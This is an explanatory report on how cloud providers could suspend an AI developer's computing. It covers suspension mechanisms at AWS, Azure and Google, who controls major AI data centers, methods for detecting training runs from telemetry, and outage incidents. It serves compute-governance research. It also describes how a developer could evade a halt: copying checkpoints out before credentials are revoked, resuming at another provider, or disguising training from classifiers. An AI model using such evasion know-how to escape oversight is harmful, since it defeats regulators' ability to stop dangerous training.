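# Cloud providers as a means of suspending an AI developer's computing

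## What cloud providers supply to AI developers and what suspension means

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over a network. A provider runs data centers, which house servers and the power and cooling equipment they need, and rents the servers to customers, called tenants, who use them remotely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of advanced AI often rent servers instead of building their own data centers, because a data center large enough to train a leading model has a very high upfront cost.

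When an AI developer rents computing, the cloud provider physically controls the machines used to train the model and could in principle switch them off. Researchers and governments are interested in this because it offers a way to halt a dangerous project without the developer's cooperation.

### What a developer rents

A training run is the computing job that produces or improves a model. The job uses training data to repeatedly adjust the model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

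Training a large AI model requires AI accelerators, chips built to do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days if the chips averaged 34% of their peak speed. That estimate looks high. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 60,000 chips would perform about 60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds = 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough. Either number of chips would use a lot of power. At up to 700 watts each, 60,000 would draw as much as 42 megawatts before cooling. The largest clusters have grown since the estimate was made.

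A training run needs a very fast internal network and storage as well as chips. Developers split the run among many chips, which exchange results at every step, so if the network breaks, the run halts even though every chip still works. Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state, including the model's weights. Hardware fails often in large clusters, so developers save checkpoints routinely and can resume from the last one. Stopping a run therefore seldom destroys it. If the last checkpoint is an hour old when a run stops abruptly, the developer loses an hour's work on every chip, plus the time the chips then stand idle.

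The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, cloud companies with very large data centers in many regions. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Heim and colleagues also count Meta, which keeps most of its computing for itself. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A provider may run its own software on a server and give the tenant a virtual machine, or it may hand over the whole physical server and leave the software to the tenant, an arrangement called bare metal. Even with bare metal, the provider controls the network.

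Providers manage all this through a control plane, the software that creates, stops and authorizes customers' machines. *Control planes and data planes*, a technical guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), classifies launching a virtual machine as a control-plane action, but the running machine as part of the "data plane", which delivers the service itself. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a machine that has already launched keeps running while the control plane is impaired, and can even come back after a reboot. Stopping a training run therefore requires someone to shut down the machines that are already on, because the run will continue if the provider only refuses the customer's new requests.

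### Four ways of cutting off a developer

Four different acts can pass for "shutting down" an AI developer, and they stop very different things.

One form of suspension is to withdraw a finished model from a managed model service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, through which customers send requests to a developer's model without handling the weights or the machines. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, AWS offered it through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that Anthropic operates (AWS 2026). Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model without some of its safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality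 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon also removed the models from its cloud. In Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, Amazon said that Anthropic had requested the removal of both models in all regions and that Anthropic's other models were not affected. Amazon may have done more than carry out this request, since the Axios headline names it alongside the White House as having ended Fable. The government lifted the controls on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised that Fable 5 would be available on its own services from the next day and on the cloud platforms as soon as possible.

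These actions withdrew a product and then restored it. The order, as Anthropic described it, covered access to two models but not the computing the company uses to train new ones.

Suspending a training job stops that job but leaves the tenant's account, stored data, earlier checkpoints and other machines untouched, along with any model it already serves to the public. According to AWS's *StopTrainingJob*, when SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for machine learning, receives a stop request, it sends the job a termination signal and then allows it 120 seconds. The training program can use that time to save its results, though it may not manage to. Amazon's own training algorithms save intermediate results automatically, but AWS's *StoppingCondition* describes this as a "best effort", since a model that has only just begun training may have nothing fit to save. A frontier developer may well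 run its own scheduling software on bare metal, though, in which case the provider has no "job" to stop and must work out which machines carry the run.

Suspending the whole account is blunter. Suspension here means a reversible cut in access while the contract stays in force, and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a standard state for it, called "disabled". According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, a disabled subscription's virtual machines are "de-allocated" (they stop and release their hardware), its storage becomes read-only and its other services are turned off. Microsoft already applies this state for routine reasons such as an expired credit, so an emergency would not need a new mechanism. Stored data, including weights and checkpoints, survives. Anything the developer runs with another provider or in its own data center continues.

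De-allocation probably matters more to a frontier developer than to an ordinary customer. A customer who loses one virtual machine can usually get another quickly, but tens of thousands of chips on a single network are much harder to replace. Unless the provider holds those chips idle for the suspended developer, the developer may have to wait for a new cluster before resuming a training run. That could take months, even if the suspension is formally reversible.

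Termination ends the contract, but its first effects are the same as those of a suspension. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, when a customer cancels, Microsoft de-allocates the machines and makes the storage read-only. It then waits 30 to 90 days before permanently deleting the data. These terms apply to ordinary subscriptions, and a contract for a large cluster may set others. Unlike suspension, termination can destroy a model if the developer has no copy of the weights elsewhere. Termination would not halt a dangerous training run any faster than suspension, and withdrawing a finished model from Bedrock would not halt such a run at all.

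### The provider as enforcer

The idea of having cloud companies suspend an AI developer's computing comes from research on compute governance, the use of computing power ("compute") as a tool for AI policy. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) made the general case. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical, their owners can withhold them much more easily than an algorithm or a data set. Chips and the hours they run can be counted. Very few companies make the chips or operate the data centers.

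Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers. As a *securer*, a provider would guard model weights and other secrets against theft. As a *record keeper*, it would track how much computing each customer rents, mostly using information it already collects for billing. As a *verifier*, it would check who its customers are and whether their use of the machines matches what they have told the regulator. As an *enforcer*, it would restrict or cut off computing for customers that break the rules. Companies in other industries already have similar duties. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks must look into suspicious transactions.

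In this scheme, a provider could enforce the rules without closing a developer's account. It could withhold a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government, slow a workload while someone reviews it, turn off one job, or pause a run that has used more computing than its approval allows.

The reasons for enforcing a suspension through cloud providers are mostly practical. Providers control the hardware, physically and through software, and already cut off customers in the ordinary course of business, so Heim and colleagues rate account-level enforcement "highly feasible". Few providers can host a frontier run, and each typically serves several developers, so a regulator has few companies to deal with. Access to rented chips is also easier to adjust than an export ban on the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Heim and colleagues'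 rating but notes that a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country and that machines on a developer's own premises are out of reach.

The rating applies only to suspending whole accounts. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not yet cut off a particular model within an account unless it could see the customer's code or data, which providers by design do not inspect. A provider acting on its own knowledge would therefore tend to stop more than the model it was targeting. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is consistent with this, because the operator of a managed model service knows which model it is serving, and the 2024 proposal excludes such services from its definition of a compute provider.

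Technical feasibility does not settle who may order a suspension. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse, and no such authority covering domestic developers. They called for new powers with an appeals process. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still describes even the milder duty to verify customers' identities as a proposal. When a provider has close financial ties to the developer, or is the same company, both gain from rapid progress, and Heim and colleagues warn of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. For developers that own their data centers, they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

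Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could compromise confidentiality. A provider that checked a developer's compliance in detail would learn things that rivals and foreign governments want to know. They reject the simplest method, letting providers read customers' code and data, and concede that even metadata about how the chips are running could reveal something about the customer's work. States might also abuse the providers' access. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the security services, and a 2022 US surveillance order that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers who feared such access might switch providers.

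Their answer is to confine the scheme to the few companies that train at the frontier, and to have providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also put some hope in confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data from the machine's operator during processing and might let a developer prove one fact about a run without revealing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines compelled access to encrypted user data under the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield were as concerned about power as about privacy, since whoever controls large amounts of computing can abuse that control, and they asked for judicial review and other procedural safeguards.

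These objections apply more strongly to verification than to suspension. Reading a developer's code is intrusive, but a provider can close an account knowing only whose it is. Heim and colleagues allow for enforcement based on outside information, such as intelligence from a law enforcement agency. However, a provider relying on such information may be unable to tell whether the run it is stopping is the dangerous one.

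The decision to suspend a developer might come from a regulator with the power to compel the provider. It might also come from the provider itself, since the 2024 proposal expects providers to enforce their own terms of service and encourages them to add conditions on safe AI development. Two questions therefore apply to any developer that rents its machines: whether its provider could choose to suspend it, and whether anyone could make the provider do so.

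## Where frontier developers run their models and who controls the sites

A data center that trains AI models often has several companies behind it. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the software through which customers rent them. At a planned site in Nueces County, Texas, Hut 8 is the developer, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda, a neocloud, will rent computing to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026). Whoever controls the building's power and whoever controls the servers could each interrupt Anthropic's work, but they would stop different things.

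### Five hosting arrangements

The most useful control is administrator access, which lets the holder start or stop a machine and change any software on it. Companies seldom disclose who has this access at a particular site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute tracks AI data centers, the arrangement between a developer and a hyperscaler at a site is often secret. Usual industry practice is a fair guide to who has access, though individual contracts may differ.

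In a shared managed cloud, the provider owns the chips, employs the site staff and has administrator access to everything beneath the customer's virtual machine or program. It can remotely switch off a single model, job or account. Frontier developers use shared clouds to sell finished models and run smaller jobs, but the largest training runs need more chips on one network than a shared pool usually has. Experts interviewed for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, noted that some cloud regions have so few AI chips that developers can train only models of limited size there in a reasonable time.

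A developer can also reserve a bare-metal cluster for months or years. The provider still owns the servers and employs the technicians, but the developer's engineers have administrator access to the operating system and everything that runs on it. The provider normally keeps separate access to each server through a small controller on the circuit board, which can cut the server's power even if the operating system is not responding. The provider can therefore switch off any server or the whole cluster, though it may not know which servers are being used for the training run.

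Some providers run a whole campus for one developer. Amazon does this for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Oracle does it for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas. The provider typically owns the chips and keeps the same controls as in a bare-metal cluster, but it could shut down the site without first working out which machines the developer uses.

Under colocation, the developer brings its own servers, or leases them from a third party, and rents space, power and cooling from a landlord. The developer holds administrator access, including to the controllers on the circuit boards. The landlord employs the guards, electricians and cooling engineers, and sometimes technicians who handle the servers on the developer's instructions. The landlord cannot log in to the machines or single out a job to stop, but it can cut the power or cooling, or lock out the developer's staff. A power cut would stop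 everything in the hall with no time to save a checkpoint. The chips may belong to another company. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. A lessor like this may have no staff on site and no access to the machines, in which case it would need a court or the landlord to stop them.

At a developer-owned site, the developer owns the chips, holds administrator access and employs or hires the staff. The electric utility is the main outside company that can still shut the site down by cutting off its power. This may not work at once, because data centers normally have diesel generators, often with enough capacity for the site's peak load, though Epoch finds this less and less true of the largest sites. Some developers are also arranging their own main power supply. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators,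 FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators, and *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. A site with its own gas plant can run without the utility but still needs someone to deliver the gas.

### The developers and their sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures size in IT power and H100-equivalents. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. H100-equivalents are the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance. The estimates are rough. Epoch expects about 80% of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

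Epoch AI estimated that these were the five largest sites by computing performance in November 2026. Epoch uses "owner" to mean the owner of the chips, who might not own or operate the building.

| Site | Users | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic | xAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
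| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google | under 473 | 637,000 |

The power figure for Pryor is an upper limit, because Pryor is not among Epoch's five largest sites by power, the smallest of which has 473 megawatts. Any of the five could hold the 60,000-chip run that Heim and colleagues described in 2024, which would take up about 6% of the Abilene site.

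OpenAI uses other companies' chips at every site where Epoch lists it as a user. It shares Microsoft sites in Atlanta, Wisconsin and Arizona. Microsoft's Wisconsin site had about 450,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's mid-2026 data, and Epoch expects it to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, which would make it the largest in the database. Stargate, the data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has more sites under way. Oracle is to own the chips in New Mexico (1,750 megawatts by 2028), Michigan, Wisconsin and a second Texas location, and SoftBank is to own those in Ohio and a third Texas location. OpenAI also has contracts with CoreWeave and AWS, but Epoch's mid-2026 data do not link it to any of their sites, so the size of those clusters is hard to establish.

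Anthropic has the most varied set of landlords. Amazon hosts it at New Carlisle and at two Mississippi sites, which had about 210,000 and 170,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Fluidstack, a neocloud, hosts it at Lake Mariner in New York State, and Nscale is to provide 460 megawatts in West Virginia. Anthropic also rents from a direct rival. Epoch names it as the only user of Colossus 1, an xAI site with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and as one of three users of Colossus 2. (SpaceX now owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions, and Epoch calls the combined business SpaceXAI.)

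Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with computing, but Epoch does not show at which sites. It links Google's sites only to Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory. Anthropic's Microsoft commitment begins in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

xAI, Meta and Google train on chips they own. Epoch's mid-2026 data put Meta's largest site, Prometheus in Ohio, at 760,000 H100-equivalents, yet Prometheus is absent from the November top five, which suggests that Epoch has since revised the figure downward. Meta is also building Hyperion in Louisiana, which Epoch expects to reach 1,632 megawatts in 2028. Google's largest project in the data, at Goodnight in Texas, could reach 2 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. Even Google relies on an outside company there, since the data center belongs to Crusoe.

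### When the developer is its own provider

The case for acting through cloud providers depends on the provider and the developer being different companies. If the US government ordered Google's cloud business to suspend Google DeepMind, Google staff would have to stop their own company's work. The same applies to Meta at Prometheus. The government can still order the developer itself to stop. But if the developer refuses, or falsely claims to have stopped, no separate cloud provider can step in. The government would then have to cut the site's power, act through the landlord if there is one, or send officers in.

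Some sites serve both developers that rely on an outside provider and developers that do not. At Colossus 2, SpaceX is an outside provider for Anthropic but not for xAI. At Fairwater Atlanta, a regulator could order Microsoft to suspend OpenAI, but Microsoft also develops its own models, and there is no outside cloud company that the regulator could order to suspend Microsoft's share of the chips.

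### Stopping computing and stopping the run

A provider's share of a developer's computing can be a misleading measure of its power over that developer. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents: 500,000 with provider A, 300,000 with provider B and 200,000 with provider C. Its main training run uses 150,000 of them, all at C, and the rest serve customers and run experiments. Suppose also that a single run cannot be spread over two providers. C could then interrupt the main run by suspending service, even though it hosts the least computing.

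If provider A suspends the developer, half of the developer's computing stops and its customers notice at once, but the training run continues. The run would continue even if A and B both suspended the developer, which would stop 80% of its computing. Suspension by C alone would stop only 20%, but that includes the whole training run. A regulator who wanted to stop the run and went to the largest provider would therefore do the most commercial damage without stopping it.

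C's suspension may not last long. If the developer keeps a recent checkpoint at A, and A has suitable chips, the developer can take 150,000 of them away from serving customers and resume the run. A's chips may not be suitable, because software written for Amazon's Trainium chips does not run on Google's or Nvidia's without changes. Anthropic uses all three, plus AMD's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's planned share sale described years of work on software that decides which chips each workload runs on. Such software would probably make an emergency move easier, although moving a half-finished run is harder than placing a new one. A regulator could be confident that the run would stay stopped only if A, B and C acted together.

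If the developer owns site C and the run is there, the two remaining providers can stop 80% of the developer's computing without affecting the run. If the run is instead using 400,000 chips at A and has 30 days left, A can stop it by suspending service, but the developer can restart from a checkpoint on its own 200,000 chips. If the chips are equally efficient, the run would proceed at half the speed. The remaining work would then take 60 days instead of 30, plus the time needed for the move, so the suspension would delay the model by about a month.

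Outsiders cannot fill in the percentages for real developers. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as one shared resource for all workloads, and it gave no breakdown by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post drawing on The Information, puts Anthropic's total capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026. New Carlisle, its largest site, would then be roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total, depending on whether the 5 gigawatts include cooling. That share does not show whether a major run takes place there, which Amazon is much better placed to know than the public.

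### Are developers moving to sites they control?

Anthropic is gaining some control over the sites where it runs its models. Anthropic (2025) announced data centers in Texas and New York that Fluidstack would build to suit its workloads. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers totaling over a gigawatt of capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. It later signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, due in 2027 and 2028. Around the end of September, it began signing leases under a program called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to make up a growing share of its spending on computing.

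Anthropic has given commercial reasons for its own computing program. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing while competing with it, so in a shortage they might serve their own AI products first. They can also learn about its business from what it rents. All three have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic expects the program to be cheaper in the long run, and it warned investors that outside suppliers' computing might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". That warning is closely related to suspension, though Anthropic raised it as a business risk.

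Under Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing from them, so "its own data centers" overstates what Anthropic is getting. Macquarie (2026) announced a similar arrangement in August, in which its funds and the Singaporean investor GIC will own Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, writes that Anthropic will neither own nor fund the buildings. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power.

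Outside companies will still be able to interrupt Anthropic's work, but probably more crudely. A hyperscaler can turn off one account or set of servers, while a landlord under a colocation-style lease can turn off a building. If a leasing company owns the chips and an investment fund owns the building, a regulator also has more companies to deal with, and perhaps none of them can see what Anthropic is running. The extent of these changes depends on who gets administrator access at the new sites, which neither Anthropic nor its partners have made clear.

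Anthropic is set to remain a customer of the hyperscalers. Reuters found that its commitments to Google and Microsoft run until 2033 and its commitment to Amazon until 2036, and Anthropic must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity. It will probably have both kinds of site for years, much like the developer that owned site C in the example.

OpenAI's finance chief has said that the company could have grown faster with more computing. OpenAI has so far dealt with the shortage by adding suppliers, and it has announced an agreement for 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*. Adding suppliers gives each one a smaller share of OpenAI's computing, but outside companies still control the chips. xAI, by contrast, has moved from training on its own machines to renting many of them out.

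### Location and jurisdiction

A government can send officers to a building on its own territory, but enforcing its laws on machines abroad is harder, and other states may object. For this reason, Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect countries that host AI computing to have more power over AI than countries that do not. They counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) that six American and Chinese hyperscalers offered in October 2023. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 offered AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22. However, eight of the nine regions with H100s, then the best chip available, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Most countries had no region, and the researchers call countries without AI chips "Compute Deserts".

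The census is now three years old, and even when new it was only a partial guide to where frontier models train. It counted regions rather than chips, and it left out Google's own chips and all private clusters. A campus like New Carlisle would not stand out in it. Epoch's data are better for this purpose and support the same conclusion. Of the 96 sites in Epoch's database, the United States has more than any other country, including 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The five largest by computing performance are all American. However, Epoch searched most thoroughly in the United States, and it estimates that its database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%.

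The US government has jurisdiction over most of the known large sites used by the main American developers, and over the companies that own the chips. Jurisdiction is more complicated at the sites they are adding abroad. OpenAI is the user of Stargate UAE, but the chips there are to belong to G42, an Emirati company. Epoch expected the site to open with about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and to reach 2 million in 2028. The US government could give orders to OpenAI, but the building and G42 would be under Emirati jurisdiction. In Johor, Malaysia, the data center company DayOne has a site at Nusajaya that already has 473 megawatts, which makes it the fifth largest in the world by Epoch's count. Epoch's mid-2026 data did not include the owner or the user of its chips, so a government that wanted to suspend a training run there would first have to find out whose it was.

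## How a provider stops a customer's training job, and how fast

Switching off the machines is probably the quickest part of stopping a training run. The provider first has to make sure it can legally act, then find the machines the run is using. Afterwards, it has to check that the work has stopped.

### From the decision to a confirmed halt

The provider starts by listing the developer's accounts and machines. A large developer may have many accounts, opened by different teams or for different regions, and the provider can look for them in its billing records. Suspending a billing account can also be quicker than suspending each resource separately. According to Google Cloud, it suspends every resource attached to the account.

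Next, the provider blocks new requests so the developer cannot start more machines. This should come before any shutdown because large training clusters often replace failed machines automatically. If the provider turned machines off a few at a time, the developer's scheduling software might treat the shutdowns as ordinary hardware failures, bring in spares and resume from the last checkpoint.

The provider then revokes the developer's credentials, the passwords and keys that staff and programs use to reach the machines and stored data. Any delay gives the developer time to move the run. A checkpoint from which a model with a trillion weights can resume training takes up roughly 14 terabytes. A developer with a connection of 100 gigabits per second could copy it to another provider in about 19 minutes. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster,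 so the provider would probably have a record of the transfer, but perhaps only after it had finished.

The provider stops the machines or cuts them off from one another only after that. It leaves the storage intact, since deleting the checkpoints would turn a reversible suspension into a permanent loss and might destroy evidence. Finally, it confirms that the machines are idle.

### What happens to a suspended account

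The large clouds' standard procedures for suspending a customer differ in ways that matter for a training run.

Google's procedure is the closest to an emergency stop. When Google Cloud suspends a project, the unit into which customers divide their work, it shuts down the existing workloads and removes users' access. It normally expects the customer to fix a violation first, but it may suspend the project without warning if the violation creates an emergency security issue. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later. It deletes some resources much sooner after marking them, including data in Cloud Storage, where a developer might well keep its checkpoints. A provider that suspended a developer during a long legal dispute would have to override this timetable.

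Microsoft's "disabled" state also stops the machines, but it leaves the customer with more access to its data. Microsoft refuses requests to create or change anything in a disabled subscription but still lets the customer retrieve and delete resources. If that applies to stored files, a developer could copy out its latest checkpoint and resume training elsewhere, or delete the records of its work. To prevent this, Microsoft would have to add restrictions beyond those of the standard disabled state.

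On AWS, suspending the account may not stop the run. According to an answer on the company's support forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, the customer loses access to its data and running machines, and all its requests to AWS services fail, but AWS does not immediately terminate the machines and keeps charging for them. A forum answer is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but if it is right, a training run could continue in a suspended account. The run might crash when it next tried to save a checkpoint to Amazon's storage service, because AWS would refuse the request, but it might continue if it saved to disks inside its own machines. AWS would therefore have to stop the machines as a separate step to be sure of ending the run.

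AWS's use of the word "suspended" can also mislead. The console for managing a group of accounts labels closed accounts "suspended" for 90 days, according to AWS's *Why do accounts in my organization show as "suspended"*. A customer can reopen a closed account within 90 days, after which AWS closes it permanently.

### Telling training from serving

A provider needs to know what each machine is doing if it wants to stop a training run while leaving the developer's public services up, but not if it suspends everything.

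Heim and colleagues claimed in 2024 that providers could probably distinguish large-scale pre-training (the first and usually longest stage of training) from inference (running a finished model for users), using information they mostly collect already. Billing records show how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. But they only show what the customer could be doing, because tens of thousands of chips on one fast network can either train a frontier model or serve a popular one.

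Network traffic is more revealing. The chips in a training run exchange results in regular patterns and have little contact with the outside world, while machines that serve users are constantly receiving requests and returning answers.

Training and inference also draw power differently. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while inference power varies with demand. Training chips tend to reach peak power at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud data in which training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peak, compared with about 21% for inference.

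Heim and colleagues qualified their claim by noting that earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy, but mostly on workloads that researchers had run themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate, they added, might be too high if a provider had to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the claim in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, including the case of a cloud tenant. They recorded nine readings every second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia chip over 1,404 runs. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of data worked almost as well as 30. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that were not training. When users disguised training in ways new to the classifier, it caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest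 cases.

These results support the 2024 claim for customers who are not hiding anything, though only at a small scale. The largest machine in the test had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of such machines. However, the classifier recognized training more reliably when the work was spread over several chips, so training on larger clusters may be easier to detect.

Bare metal is a harder case because the tenant, unlike Rahman and Tajdari's cloud tenant, controls the operating system that reports the readings and could send false ones. The provider would need measurements from outside the tenant's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Fitting probes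 to a whole frontier cluster would be a large job.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests using one meter for a whole facility instead. With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the power data were simulated, and some inference and non-AI workloads can produce the same rhythm as training.

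Reinforcement learning complicates this because much of the training run consists of inference. The model produces large numbers of answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Heim and colleagues' rating covers only pre-training and inference.

A provider also cannot use any of these methods to identify which training run it has found. If a regulator told the provider to stop the run producing a particular model, the provider would need the developer's help or outside intelligence, or would have to guess from the size of the cluster.

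Providers already handle a simpler version of this problem. Google Cloud alerts customers to cryptocurrency mining and malware in their projects, and explains how to appeal if it has suspended their resources. These cases are simpler because the owner of a hacked account usually wants the mining to stop, while a developer would rarely want its training run stopped.

### Shared cloud and bare metal

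In a shared cloud, the provider can use its own software to stop a virtual machine, whether or not the customer's program responds to a shutdown request, and can run a script to do the same to thousands of machines.

On a bare-metal server, the provider usually has no software of its own that could stop a training job. Heim and colleagues do not describe how a provider would cut off an account in that case, but it would probably have to cut the server's power or network connection.

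The provider can turn off each server through the controller on its circuit board. However, turning off a whole cluster at once causes a sudden drop in the site's electricity demand, so it may have to turn the servers off in stages.

The provider can instead disable the network links between the servers, which stalls the run almost immediately. The servers stay on with their disks intact, which makes a mistake easier to undo. The provider must cut the internal network, because training needs so little contact with the outside that blocking the cluster's internet connection might not stop the run. Even with the internal network down, each server can still run small jobs on its own chips.

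Either way, the provider can confirm the halt from measurements that the developer does not control. Traffic between the servers should fall to almost nothing, and power draw should fall to the level of idle machines. The account's status page is less reliable because it can lag. Microsoft notes that a cancellation can take up to 10 minutes to appear in its customer portal. The provider cannot confirm whether the developer has resumed the run on another company's machines.

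### What accidental suspensions show

The best evidence on speed comes from mistakes. In May 2024, Google's systems deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff had set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the tool set a one-year term. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper, because Google sent notices only for deletions that customers had requested.

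The deletion removed the private cloud from both of its zones, which are separate groups of data centers within a region. UniSuper's backups survived in Google's separate storage service, and the two companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the system. UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. TechSpot reports that the outage began on May 2 and that services were fully restored on May 15.

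UniSuper's recovery time is a poor guide to how long it takes to reverse a suspension, because its machines were deleted. The case shows that a provider's software can remove a large customer's machines without anyone deciding to at the time. It also shows the value of storing backups where the same command cannot delete them.

A more recent incident is closer to what would happen to an AI developer. On May 19, 2026, Google wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, and all of Railway's machines on Google's cloud stopped. The suspension was part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google did not contact the customers first. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline, in which the first checks failed at 22:10 UTC and users could not log in at 22:11. The report puts the suspension at 22:20, but that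 cannot be right, because Railway had identified the cause by 22:19.

Railway contacted its Google account manager at 22:22 and regained access to the account at 22:29, 19 minutes after the first failure. But its machines were still off and its disks unreachable. The last disks came back at 23:54, and the machines did not begin to recover until 01:30, after a further delay in restoring the network. Railway says the outage lasted about eight hours. A suspended AI developer should also expect a slow recovery. The provider may lift the suspension in minutes, but rebuilding a cluster of thousands of machines takes much longer, even if the provider has not given them to other customers.

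The suspension also cut users off from workloads that Google did not host. Railway's workloads on AWS and on its own servers kept running, but the network got its routes to them from a system on Google's cloud. Once the network's saved routes began to expire at 22:35, users could no longer reach those workloads. Similarly, if an AI developer's scheduling software runs at one provider, a suspension there might disrupt its training run at another. Railway's users also could not retrieve their database backups during the outage, according to InfoQ (2026). A developer whose only checkpoints were in the suspended account would likewise be unable to resume training elsewhere.

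Railway had an account manager to call, but smaller customers may wait much longer. Google promises to answer appeals within two business days. In an unverified post in the Google forum thread *Project suspended for 14+ days due to “abusive activity consistent with hijacking”*, one user reported receiving only automatic replies for more than 30 days.

None of these accounts describes a provider stopping a frontier training run, so any estimate of how long that would take has to be based on cases like Railway's.

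### Adding up the delay

The time from a request to a confirmed halt is a sum:

delay = legal review + identification + execution + confirmation

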